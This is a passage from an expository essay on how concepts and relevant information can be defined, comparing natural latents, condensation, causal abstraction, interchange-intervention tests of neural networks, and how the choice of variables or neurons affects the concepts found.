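These conditions can hold even when some scores are poor. For example, 25 of the 50 cells reveal the hidden bit almost perfectly, but answering a question about one cell still uses nearly half a bit too much information. Eisenstat's own example uses biased dice. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and every die contributes to many observations. No single sum reveals a die's bias, but enough sums together do if the numbers of dice and rolls are suitable.

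### Converting between the two theories

A natural latent Λ becomes a condensation if Λ is the top latent, each bottom latent stores one whole observation, and every other latent is empty. The conditioned score counts only what the bottom latents add to Λ, so the excess for a query A is the mediation error among its observations X_A plus H(Λ|X_A). If both errors of the natural latent are at most ε, the excess is at most 2ε.

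Going the other way generally gives a weaker result. If a condensation has excess at most ε for every query, then for any set of observations, the bundle of all latents that contribute to two or more of them mediates between those observations to within ε. All but any one of the observations determine the bundle to within ε, but one observation alone may not. In the magnet, the bundle for all three parts is the field and the noise. Any two parts reveal both bits, while X₃ alone reveals only the field.

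The latents common to all the chosen observations form an ordinary natural latent if almost nothing is shared by only some of those observations. Suppose the latents that contribute to several of the observations, but not all, have at most η bits of entropy given the common latents. The common latents are then redundant to within ε, and their mediation error is at most ε plus η for each observation. One condensation can therefore supply many natural latents, for different choices of observations. In the magnet example, the natural latent of X₁ and X₃ is the field, while that of X₁ and X₂ is the field and the noise together.

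The uniqueness theorem for natural latents is also a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. A latent that contributes to every observation has nothing above it, so its bundle contains only itself. Two perfect condensations must therefore agree on it exactly.

### One notebook per question

A reader of Demski's review worried that the best arrangement might be one notebook for each question, which would make condensation a poor theory of concepts. The reply was that the best arrangement typically recovers the latents someone would naturally use to model the problem, and that the way to see this is to work through examples. Another comment was that one notebook per question is always "perfect". This is true if visitors ask only one question at a time, but if they ask several, it is true only when the answers are independent. In the magnet, storing the parts whole takes six bits for X₁ and X₂,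 when four would be enough.

The reply depends on the rule that visitors can combine questions, which Demski finds artificial. "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" could count as a single, more complex question. If each combination had its own notebook and the clerk could fetch only that one, compressing every answer separately would minimize retrieval, and no shared concepts would appear. Demski suggests counting storage as well. Separate notebooks for all seven queries about the magnet would hold 25 bits, whereas the sorted latents hold five. A theory that trades retrieval against storage might then favour shared concepts without the tagging rule, but its results could depend on how it weights the two.

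Demski also objects that the theory, like mutual information, ignores how much computation an answer takes. A clerk who needs a thousand years to work out an answer from a short notebook scores the same as one who reads it off the page.

A version of the theory that uses actual strings of text in place of random variables has a smaller difficulty. Even if a coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, someone who records a single flip has to write a 0 or a 1, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record, and there is no reason to introduce the bias as a concept. Demski considers grouping several flips into each observation, but prefers symbols of variable length, so that writing "heads" for this coin would add almost nothing to the record. It remains unclear how to build that into the full theory.

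### Which data condense well

Some distributions have no good condensation. For example, if three fair bits must contain an even number of 1s, any two of them are independent, so no latent that varies can be computed from each bit alone. If we store the three bits separately, answering a question about all of them requires reading three bits, although any two determine the third. Moving everything into a top latent reduces this to two bits, but then a question about one bit also requires reading two.

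A commenter on the review asked why condensation should give any hope of interpreting AI systems, since different kinds of AI may organize information differently. The reply was that Eisenstat's theorem is some evidence that different minds will organize the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that this happens under certain conditions. A follow-up comment asked how strong that evidence is, and complained that such mathematical theories often depend on questionable assumptions that limit what their theorems mean. The strength of the evidence depends on how often real data meet the theorem's conditions. Eisenstat asks for examples less artificial than the dice.

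A picture of a tree shows why such examples may be hard to find. One latent might give the tree's position and rough shape, and others the details of each branch. If branches are much smaller than the tree, we can ignore any one branch and still infer the overall shape, which keeps the concepts well separated. If a branch is a large part of the tree, its details are hard to separate from the overall shape.

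A random walk has structure at every scale. We can describe a walk of 1,000 steps by giving its position at step 500, then at a point inside each half, and so on. Someone else might divide the walk first at step 480. Their first latent, the position at step 480, predicts the position at step 500 with a typical error of about 4.5 steps, so the two first latents don't match. But their later divisions include points closer to step 500, and a few of these positions determine our first latent fairly well. Both descriptions satisfy the condition on dependence exactly, and nothing in the walk favours one over the other. Eisenstat expects this kind of few-to-one relation between concepts rather than a one-to-one match. He raises the same question about the Ising model near its critical temperature, where the coarse-grained variables of renormalization resemble his latents. It is not yet known how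 closely two different coarse-graining rules would have to agree under the theorem.

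## Relevance as what survives intervention: causal abstraction

Natural latents and condensation both sort information by what someone could learn from it. People also want concepts they can act on. An engineer cares about a gear's speed partly because changing it changes how fast the fan turns. Theories of causal abstraction start from this use, so in them a simple model of a system is good if it correctly predicts what would happen when someone intervenes.

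### Two routes to the same answer

A structural causal model consists of variables and an equation for each one that computes its value from other variables and from background conditions outside the model. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) calls a full setting of the background conditions a context. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context determines the value of every variable. A probability distribution over contexts then determines the probabilities of those values. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

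Each of the 50 cells copies a hidden bit H according to the equation Xᵢ = H ⊕ Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is 1 if a copying error occurs and 0 otherwise, and ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The context is the value of H and the values of the 50 Nᵢ. Overwriting the seventh cell with a 1 changes its equation to X₇ = 1, and the other 49 cells still copy H.

In 2017, Rubenstein and co-authors proposed a way to compare a detailed model L with a simpler model H. It uses two functions. The function τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and ω matches interventions on the detailed model with interventions on the simple one. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

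τ(P_L[i]) = P_H[ω(i)],

where P_L[i] is the distribution of detailed states after the intervention. On the left, we intervene on the detailed system and then summarize the results. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters and two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The simple model keeps only the three groups' vote totals and the winner. If the only permitted interventions are running or not running each advertisement, the two routes agree. But if someone could also change the third voter's vote, it would be unclear what that corresponds to in the simple model, since a total doesn't record who voted which way.

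### Stronger definitions

An exact transformation can hold between unrelated models, such as a model of a gearbox and a model of an election. Suppose that the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and that each model has one context with probability 1. Each model then has a single possible outcome, and we can choose a τ that sends every state of one model to the outcome of the other. By this definition, each model could be an abstraction of the other.

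Beckers and Halpern therefore require the condition to hold for every distribution over the detailed contexts, which they call a uniform transformation. When there are countably many permitted interventions, this is equivalent to having a function τ_U from detailed contexts to simple ones such that

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context *u* and permitted intervention *i*. The models must now agree case by case, so a convenient choice of probabilities can't hide a difference.

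A convenient choice of interventions can still make causally different models count as transformations of each other. For example, suppose two models each have two binary variables. In one model, the second variable copies the first, and the allowed interventions set only the first. In the other, the variables are independent, and the allowed interventions set both to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link.

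Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by letting τ determine ω. Setting some detailed variables leaves a range of detailed states possible. It corresponds to a simple intervention only if τ maps that range onto exactly the states that the simple intervention leaves possible. They also require that τ reach every state of the simple model, so that the simple model can't contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks. They call the result a τ-abstraction, and strengthen it in two steps:

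- In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the simple model has a detailed counterpart, and every detailed intervention that has a simple counterpart is permitted. The modeller can't leave out the awkward ones.
- A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the detailed variables fall into separate groups, one for each simple variable, perhaps with some left over. Each simple variable is a function of its own group.

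For example, we can summarize an object's mass, velocity and height by its kinetic and potential energy. If people can only set all three quantities together, the energies are a good abstraction. Setting the mass alone changes the energies of a moving object above the ground, but under the definition this intervention corresponds to doing nothing, because the velocity and height could still be anything and so every combination of energies remains possible. The energies are therefore not a strong abstraction, and whether they are an adequate summary depends on what people can do to the object.

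*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) avoids this kind of difficulty by permitting only interventions that set whole groups of variables at once. Under that restriction, an average can be a causal summary. Suppose many variables in one patch of metal have linear effects on many variables in another. The average of the first patch controls the average of the second if every variable in the first has the same total effect on the second. If the total effects differ, two interventions with the same average can have different results. This condition differs from redundancy, which depends on whether every part reveals the average, not on how strongly each part acts.

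The groups in a constructive abstraction also show where each simple variable is in the detailed system, which an exact transformation doesn't. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under corresponding interventions without this information.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that one equation covers most of these definitions. It requires that summarizing the inputs and then using the simple model give the same result as using the detailed model and then summarizing. They distinguish two ways of matching the models. An upward abstraction starts from particular detailed interventions and translates those that have a simple counterpart. A downward abstraction starts from a question about the simple model, such as what happens when a given variable is set, and assigns it a procedure on the detailed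 system. Authors usually present causal abstraction as upward, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental. It makes clear that every simple question needs a detailed counterpart, while most interventions on individual atoms need no simple one. They also define a stricter version, in which each mechanism of the simple model must correspond to a definite arrangement of detailed mechanisms.

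### Measuring error

Few real summaries satisfy these equations exactly. An approximate version requires choosing how to measure the gap between the two routes, which interventions to test, and whether to report the largest gap or the average.

Another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples shows how much these choices can matter. In their simplified model, two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, are each either high or low. Someone with high LDL and low HDL has a 90% chance of heart disease, and everyone else has a 10% chance. "Total cholesterol" treats high LDL with low HDL as the same state as low LDL with high HDL, so a simple model based on it must assign both the same risk. The best compromise is 50%, which makes the largest error 40 percentage points.

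The average error is much smaller if we weight each intervention by how often people naturally have the cholesterol levels it sets. In this model, diet usually moves the two kinds of cholesterol together, so they differ only 18% of the time, and the average error is 0.18 × 40, or about 7 points. A doctor who wants to raise one kind and lower the other would care more about the 40-point error.

The difference between LDL and HDL is a better summary. It merges "both high" with "both low", which have the same effect on disease, so merging them causes no error. Xia and Bareinboim prove that an exact abstraction essentially requires this in general. Detailed states that the summary merges must have the same effects on all the simple variables in every context.

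### Prediction without control

In the shared-bit example, we can predict one block's majority from the other's, but we can't use one block to control the other. The majorities of the two 25-cell blocks, A and B, almost always agree, yet overwriting one block does not change the other.

Two simple models fit the observations of A and B equally well. In one, the hidden bit causes both majorities. In the other, A causes B, and B copies it with a tiny error. If the allowed interventions are setting the hidden bit or whole blocks, the common-cause model satisfies the commuting condition exactly. Setting a single cell could change the majority in a nearly evenly split block, but this would happen less than once in a million tries. The copying model fails when someone sets A, because it wrongly predicts that B will almost certainly match.

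On a redundancy account, the hidden bit and the two majorities are one concept. They differ so rarely that each is nearly a relabelling of the others, and each is an almost perfect natural latent. On a causal account, they are three concepts, because setting the hidden bit changes both blocks while setting either majority changes only its own block. Someone can forecast the second block from whichever of the three is easiest to observe, but to change it they have to act on the hidden bit or on the second block itself.

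The same mistake is easy to make with real data. Xia and Bareinboim describe a cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Half the patients are wealthy, and they are much more likely to take both doses. The drug works only for wealthy patients who take both doses, giving them a 90% chance of recovery, while everyone else has a 10% chance.

Researchers then build a simple model with just two variables: whether a patient completed the treatment and whether the patient recovered. Because about 94% of patients who complete the treatment are wealthy, 85.3% of those who complete it recover. The model has treatment cause recovery, and it reproduces this figure and every other observable frequency of the two variables. But it is badly wrong about the drug's effect. It predicts that 85.3% of patients would recover if everyone were given both doses, when only 50% would.

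The simple model goes wrong because it leaves out wealth's influence on its two variables. Xia and Bareinboim construct another model with the same two variables and a hidden common cause, and it gives the correct 50%. An abstraction can therefore omit a variable as long as it keeps that variable's influence on the remaining ones.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a simple model that matches all the observational probabilities will almost never match all the effects of interventions, so more observations of the same kind wouldn't help. This seriously limits every account that defines relevance by mutual information alone. Such an account can identify what is worth measuring, but identifying what is worth changing requires experiments or assumptions about causes.

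### Interventions and outcomes in place of distance

A causal account replaces distance with two choices: which interventions people may carry out and which outcomes the summary must preserve. A detail is irrelevant if no permitted intervention on it changes any of those outcomes. If the outcome is the state of the second block, the whole first block is irrelevant, even if the two blocks touch.

In the noisy chain, setting the fifth cell to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance that the sixth is 1 from 10% to 90%, but the chance that the fifteenth is 1 rises only from about 45% to 55%. So the effect of an intervention still fades along the chain, and someone still has to decide how small an effect to ignore.

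The main argument for this approach is that people care about distance only because distant details usually make no difference to them, and a causal account defines relevance directly by whether a detail makes a difference. Experiments can also refute its claims. If a proposed summary treats two states as equivalent, an experimenter can produce both and compare the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that a valid abstraction shows how to control the system. Someone can decide what to do in terms of a few simple variables, translate the decision into an operation on the detailed system, and change one variable while leaving the others as they were.

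However, Wentworth's worry in *Public Static* applies here too, since a modeller could pick the interventions and outcomes that suit a favourite model. Strong abstraction limits the choice of interventions, but it doesn't determine which outcomes matter, and many summaries qualify. For example, a full microscopic model is an abstraction of itself, and the first cell of the noisy chain alone is a constructive abstraction of the whole chain, because nothing that happens to the later cells affects it. The definitions can therefore be used to test a proposed summary but not to find one, and they don't require the summary to be small.

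### Swapping activations inside a network

Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of test because researchers can inspect every unit and set it to any value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose the theory in *Causal Abstraction* as a common foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find understandable algorithms inside networks. The detailed model is the network, and the simple model is an algorithm that researchers think it may use.

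The basic experiment is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the activations of the units that supposedly hold some variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on a different input, the base, but replace those units' activations with the recorded ones.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input too, but give the variable the value it would have for the source input.
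4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network and the causal model give the same answer after corresponding interventions. It averages error over the inputs tested and scores only the final answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network small enough to check by hand. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The suspected algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are each 0 or 1. The network's first layer has four units, with values max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The first pair matches if the first two units are both zero. The remaining layers output zero when the answer is yes and a positive number when it is no.

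For example, if the base is 0,0,1,1, the answer is yes because both pairs match. In the source 0,1,0,0, the first pair differs. If we copy the first two units from the source run into the base run, the network's answer changes to no. The algorithm's answer also changes to no when we set its value for the first pair to "differs". The network and the algorithm give the same answer for all 256 combinations of base and source, so the accuracy is 100%. If we copy only the first unit, they give the same answer for 176 of the 256, or 69%, because that unit responds to only one of the two ways a pair can differ.

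Training rarely produces such a tidy network, since a variable is usually spread over many units and each unit contributes to several variables. Researchers therefore learn an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. In distributed alignment search, they assign some of these coordinates to each variable and adjust the map until swapping the coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's answers. They then measure how often the swaps give the right answers on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the matching task, no grouping of individual units worked, but rotating the coordinates was enough to reveal the algorithm.

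In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated this test with a three-layer network that solved the matching task more than 99% of the time. Each object was a list of four numbers. With linear alignment maps, the algorithm fitted well in the early layers but much worse in the third. Allowing non-linear maps made the accuracy nearly perfect in all three layers. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map, and the poor linear fit in the third layer is not enough to show that the network had already combined the two comparisons by then.

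They also tried a different algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing between two answers. This may not rule out the algorithm, because further experiments suggested that the first object's identity was still present in the activations and that the map was not powerful enough to use it.

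### Every network, every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on the alignment map, the test can't reject any algorithm that solves the task. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
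- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, there is always an alignment map for which the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention. Roughly, this is because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It can convert the activations into the values the algorithm's variables should have and, after a swap, convert the new combination of values into activations that lead to the required answer. The map can therefore perform the computation that the experiment was supposed to find in the network.

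A circuit described by Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how this can happen on a small scale. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches but never uses the result. Separately, it computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. If we define a new variable that is 1 when the unused result agrees with the final answer, that variable is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so the circuit now appears to contain both intermediate steps of the algorithm. But intervening on whether the first pair matches requires changing the unused result and also rewriting the function that computes the final answer.

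Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't do the task at all, which the theorem doesn't cover. On the matching task, they reached over 80% accuracy with randomly weighted networks. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Ana and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", which should continue with "Ana". The suspected algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

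Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned this task, but non-linear maps gave 100% accuracy on models of every size before any training. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters scored lower than their untrained versions. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only once training was complete.

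This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but they cited small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols this way. Even a linear map may supply part of the solution, since Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

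### Generalization as a further test

Sutter and colleagues suggest that one way to tell a real discovery from a lookup table is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to learn it. When they learned the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. They prove that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this into a reply. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very strange map, because the map still lets someone control the network in principle. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by working out whether each pair matches, we expect the child to be able to do the same with pairs of arrows. An explanation should support such predictions, and is unlikely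 to if its variables do not reflect how the system works.

They cite evidence that some linear maps pass this test. In one line of work, researchers located the variables a language model uses for tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. These variables helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly after an incidental change to the task, such as a switch from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

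This is a good reason to distrust the maps that worked on random networks. But it also means researchers have to decide which new inputs count as the same task and which re-descriptions of a system count as real variables, whereas the causal account was supposed to define relevance by interventions and outcomes alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and kinds of task, and Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

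## Does the answer depend on how the system is divided into parts?

Several accounts of relevance, including causal abstraction, depend on a choice of variables. We can't draw Markov blankets without first dividing the system into small parts, or coarse-grain a magnet without lattice sites. Natural latents and condensation start from a list of observables, and a causal model starts from variables that someone can set separately.

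Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in 2023 that all of Wentworth's definitions relied on dividing the system into parts, and that there was no good theory for finding the right division. If a different division gives a different summary, choosing the parts implicitly chooses the distance.

### Two particles described in two ways

Their example is a pair of particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Suppose, for instance, that both are near +5 cm or both are near −5 cm, with equal probability, and that each position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Either position alone indicates the wrong side less than once in three million tries. Once we know the side, the positions are independent. The side is therefore an almost perfect natural latent, and it carries one bit of information.

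We can describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the separation between them. The centre of mass is near +5 or −5 cm, with an error of 0.71 cm. The separation has an average of zero and a spread of 1.41 cm whichever side the particles are on. When two normal errors are independent and equally large, their average and difference are also independent, so the new variables share no information and the natural latent over them is a constant.

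The side is still easy to read from the centre of mass, but the separation doesn't reveal it, so the theory now treats it as a private detail of one variable. In condensation, the side's label now contains only one observation instead of both. The causal account has a similar problem, because which actions count as an intervention on a single variable depends on the description. Setting one particle's position changes both the centre of mass and the separation, while setting the centre of mass alone means moving both particles by the same amount.

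A change of variables can also create a concept. Suppose a switch in London has a voltage near +5 or −5, with an error of 1, and an instrument in Lima produces unrelated noise of the same size around zero. If someone records only the sum and the difference of the two readings, both reveal the position of the switch. That position now counts as a concept under the definition because two variables have it in common, even though the switch and the instrument are not connected.

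Copying or merging variables has simpler effects. If we list the first particle's position twice, each copy determines the other, so Wentworth's resampling procedure conserves the exact position. As with the magnet's noise spins, no single natural latent then covers all three variables, because only two of them share the exact position. If we merge the two particles into one variable, the side is no longer redundant, because no other variable carries it.

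### What physical locality settles

Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division, because each patch of space directly affects only the patches next to it. Nobody has a good reason to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches, and we don't perceive the world that way. We can still describe the inside of each patch however we like, since this only relabels the patch's states.

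This works well for London and Lima. Physicists who use redundancy to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction have the same difficulty, and several resolve it the same way. They require the branches to stay the same under any change of variables within a region, but the branches may differ under changes that mix regions.

The two-particle example is harder to settle. One of Wentworth's three critics answered that the centre of mass and the distances from it are a reasonable description of many particles, and physics gives some support for this. If the two particles exert forces only on each other, their centre of mass moves at a constant velocity whatever the separation does, and the separation follows an equation of its own. By contrast, neither particle's position can be predicted without the other's. The choice of description therefore depends on which physical property we want the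 variables to have. The positions each have a location in space, while the centre of mass and the separation can each be predicted without the other.

It is also hard to say how much mixing counts as local. Suppose we have 1,024 particles in a row and replace each neighbouring pair with its average and its difference, then do the same to neighbouring pairs of averages, and so on. Every step combines only two adjacent groups, but after ten rounds we have one overall average and 1,023 differences, and we can tell which side all the particles are on only from the average. Wentworth would allow small sets of variables to be redrawn together, which makes the early rounds harmless. But the sets have to be larger than the range of the mixing, so the theory again requires a length.

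Locality therefore works well for gears and gases, as long as the patches are much larger than the fine detail and much smaller than the object. It helps much less with concepts such as "illegal", whose instances aren't next to each other in any useful sense.

### Agreeing on some division

Communication may not require a unique division. Wentworth and Lorell assume only that Alice and Bob can agree on *some* way to divide a set of observables, and the two may disagree about any observables outside that set. Different divisions can then have different natural latents without contradiction. For example, layers of air around a toaster share information about its temperature, while observations of the toaster at different hours share information about its serial number, and two people can discuss both properties.

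But Alice and Bob must also agree on which variables their latents explain. If Bob thinks in terms of centre of mass and separation, a constant latent is enough for him, because those variables are already independent. That latent, however, leaves a whole bit of dependence between the particles' positions unexplained. The theorem then limits Alice's uncertainty about the side, given Bob's latent, to roughly one bit, which rules nothing out. Bob's variables still determine the side, but he has no reason to make it a concept. This reply preserves translation between people who already divide the world in compatible ways, and gives up on a single list of concepts that everyone must share.

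### Regrouping and mixing

Changing the groups is usually much safer than changing the variables. If a latent is natural over a list of parts, it is also natural over any two or more larger groups made from those parts, because the groups are still independent given the latent and each contains at least one part that reveals it. Neither error can grow. For example, there are about 63 trillion ways to split the 50 cells that copy a hidden bit into two blocks of 25, and all give the same answer.

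Splitting groups into smaller parts is less safe, because a part can be too small to identify the concept. A single atom from a dog could also have come from a cat or an elephant, but a large enough piece of tissue, or the dog's DNA, could not. Whoever divides the system has to choose a part size large enough to avoid this.

Mixing also tends to matter less in larger groups. Suppose 1,000 particles are all near +5 or all near −5, and we replace their positions with 1,000 random mixtures, chosen so that the errors remain independent and equally large. If we then split the mixtures into two halves, each half still shows which side the particles are on, with a signal about 112 times the size of the error. Only a special choice of variables, such as the centre of mass and the differences, puts the whole signal in one variable, so the two-particle example is less typical than it first appears.

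However, random mixing also turns information held in one variable into information shared by many. Suppose instead that only particle 7 can be near +5 or −5, while the other 999 stay near zero. In the original description, only particle 7's own variable carries information about which side it is on. After random mixing, each half of the variables carries a signal 3.5 times the size of the error, so someone who reads one half would get particle 7's side wrong only about once in 5,000 tries. Grouping preserves most of the information that the parts really share, but we can't use it to identify which of the new shared information is an artefact of the mixing.

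### Nearness inside a neural network

Physical space does not settle these questions for a neural network. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through many layers. The physical arrangement of the chips that hold these numbers has little to do with the computation.

Lauren Greenspan and co-authors propose applying renormalization to networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (February 2026), and they consider several notions of nearness or scale:

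- Tokens. Two words are near if few words separate them. Grammar is mostly a matter of nearby tokens, while the topic, the speaker and the emotional tone stay stable over long stretches.
- Layers. Distance is the number of processing steps between two stages of the computation.
- Data structure. Pieces of language are near if they are close in a graph of how language fits together, even if they are far apart on the page.
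- Kernel distance. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are to the network. One common kernel asks how much a small training step on one input would change the output for the other.
- Noise level. An image generator called a diffusion model learns to remove noise in stages. Heavy noise hides textures and edges first and the overall composition last, so the coarse features are those that remain predictable at many noise levels.

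Distance in the text can differ greatly from distance in a model's computation. A pronoun may be thousands of tokens from the name it refers to, but a transformer, the usual design for language models, can connect them directly within one layer. When it does, the tokens in between are not a Markov blanket.

The full set of activations after a layer is a real blanket between the text and the output, so the telephone theorem applies to layers, but we may learn very little from it. If different inputs always produce different activations, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem requires, no layer loses any information about the text, and the surviving summary is the text itself.

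Greenspan and co-authors don't expect one correct scale, and think that a single natural scale, if one exists, is probably a combination of those researchers can already track. They also distinguish the resolution a network reached in training from the resolution an interpretability tool imposes. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained to re-express the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. When researchers enlarge this set, a "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A good tool would stop at the finest distinctions the network learned. If the tool's measure of distance doesn't match how the network's parts interact, coarse-graining could produce a description that is harder to understand than the network.

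In physics, many different coarse-graining schemes lead to the same large-scale theory, which is some reason to hope that how a system is divided may not matter much. The same may be true of networks, but the schemes used for a magnet agree partly because they all start from the same short-range interactions.

### Distances from statistics alone

If physical position doesn't show which parts of a system should count as close, the parts can be grouped using correlations in the data. William Bialek and colleagues used this approach on recordings of more than a thousand neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, a part of the brain where cells that act together need not be neighbours. They paired the two most correlated cells, then the two most correlated of those remaining, and so on. They replaced each pair with the sum of its activity, then repeated the process on the sums. If the cells were independent,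 the distribution of these sums would approach a bell curve. It appeared to settle into a different shape, which suggests that the cells' collective behaviour has structure that persists across scales.

The method works on the noisy chain, where the correlation between cells *n* steps apart is 0.8ⁿ. The negative logarithm of the correlation is proportional to *n*, so we can recover the order of the cells from the correlations alone. In the shared-bit example, every pair of cells has correlation 0.64, so all the cells are equally far apart. Pairing by correlation also puts each of Koch-Janusz and Ringel's noise spins in the same group as its partner, even if they are ten sites apart, where a narrow buffer would miss the connection.

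But correlations depend on the variables we start with. The positions of the two particles have a correlation of 0.96, while their centre of mass and separation are uncorrelated. Bialek and colleagues' other approach is to keep the principal components, the combinations of variables that vary most. Rotating the variables doesn't affect these, but changing the units does. In centimetres, the centre of mass has a variance of 25.5 and the separation a variance of 2, so the centre of mass comes first. If we switch the separation to millimetres, its variance becomes 200 and it comes first.

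Bayesian renormalization avoids the problem of units by measuring how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. One such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of bits of evidence that one observation provides for the true distribution over its rival. If a coin's true chance of landing heads is 51% and the rival hypothesis is 50%, it takes about 3,500 flips to collect one bit of evidence. If the true chance is 1.1% and the rival is 0.1%, it takes about 42. The chances differ by one percentage point in both cases, but the second pair is much farther apart by this measure.

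In this approach, the number of observations someone can make sets the scale. If that many observations couldn't distinguish two models, the difference between them counts as fine detail, and coarse-graining removes it. Relabelling the full data therefore can't change the distance, as the example of the two particles shows.

| | Positions | Centre of mass and separation |
|---|---|---|
| Information the two variables share (bits) | 1 | 0 |
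| Evidence for the side from the first variable (bits) | 72 | 144 |
| Evidence for the side from the second variable (bits) | 72 | 0 |
| Evidence for the side from both (bits) | 144 | 144 |

The last row is the same in both descriptions, as critics of the other definitions wanted, but only because we record everything. An observer who measures only the separation could never tell the sides apart, so the choice of what to observe still matters. The distance is also between two hypotheses about a system, not between two of its parts. We can use it to show that the side is worth knowing, but not to determine whether the side is a shared concept or a private detail, which was the original question.

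### Are neurons the natural parts?

Neurons are one obvious set of parts in a network. Most layers of a language model contain thousands of them, in a component called the MLP. Each neuron computes a number from a token's current state, multiplies its output vector (a fixed list of numbers) by that number, and adds the result to the state.

One reason to treat neurons as the parts of a network is that the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately. For example, the function max(0, x) turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead convert the pair to its sum and difference, apply the function to those, and convert back, we get (1, −1). Mixing neurons therefore changes the computation, whereas the next layer's weights can largely undo a rotation of the state that passes between layers.

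This shows that neurons are special to the network's arithmetic, but they could still be useless as concepts. In an early example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features depending on the context. They add that even a perfect list of features wouldn't give a clean map of connections. Features have to interact through a state with too few dimensions, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Measuring nearness by the size of the weights would put such features next to each other.

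Several studies from 2026 are much more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce, and used them to trace which parts of a network cause its behaviour. This removes one of the main reasons for replacing neurons. Neurons still aren't the only good division, because autoencoder features are quite different and did equally well, and the two equally sparse sets may not give the same concepts.

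Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay offered as a working hypothesis. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Much of what had looked like arbitrary mixing came from neurons expanding to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

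Cammarata acknowledges how much these percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what the person labelling the neurons counts as one thing, which is again a choice about how to divide the world. The experiments on image models are more informative about scale. Cammarata trained versions of one model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several more specific neurons. If this holds generally, neurons are meaningful parts at every size, but the size of the network determines how finely they divide the world.

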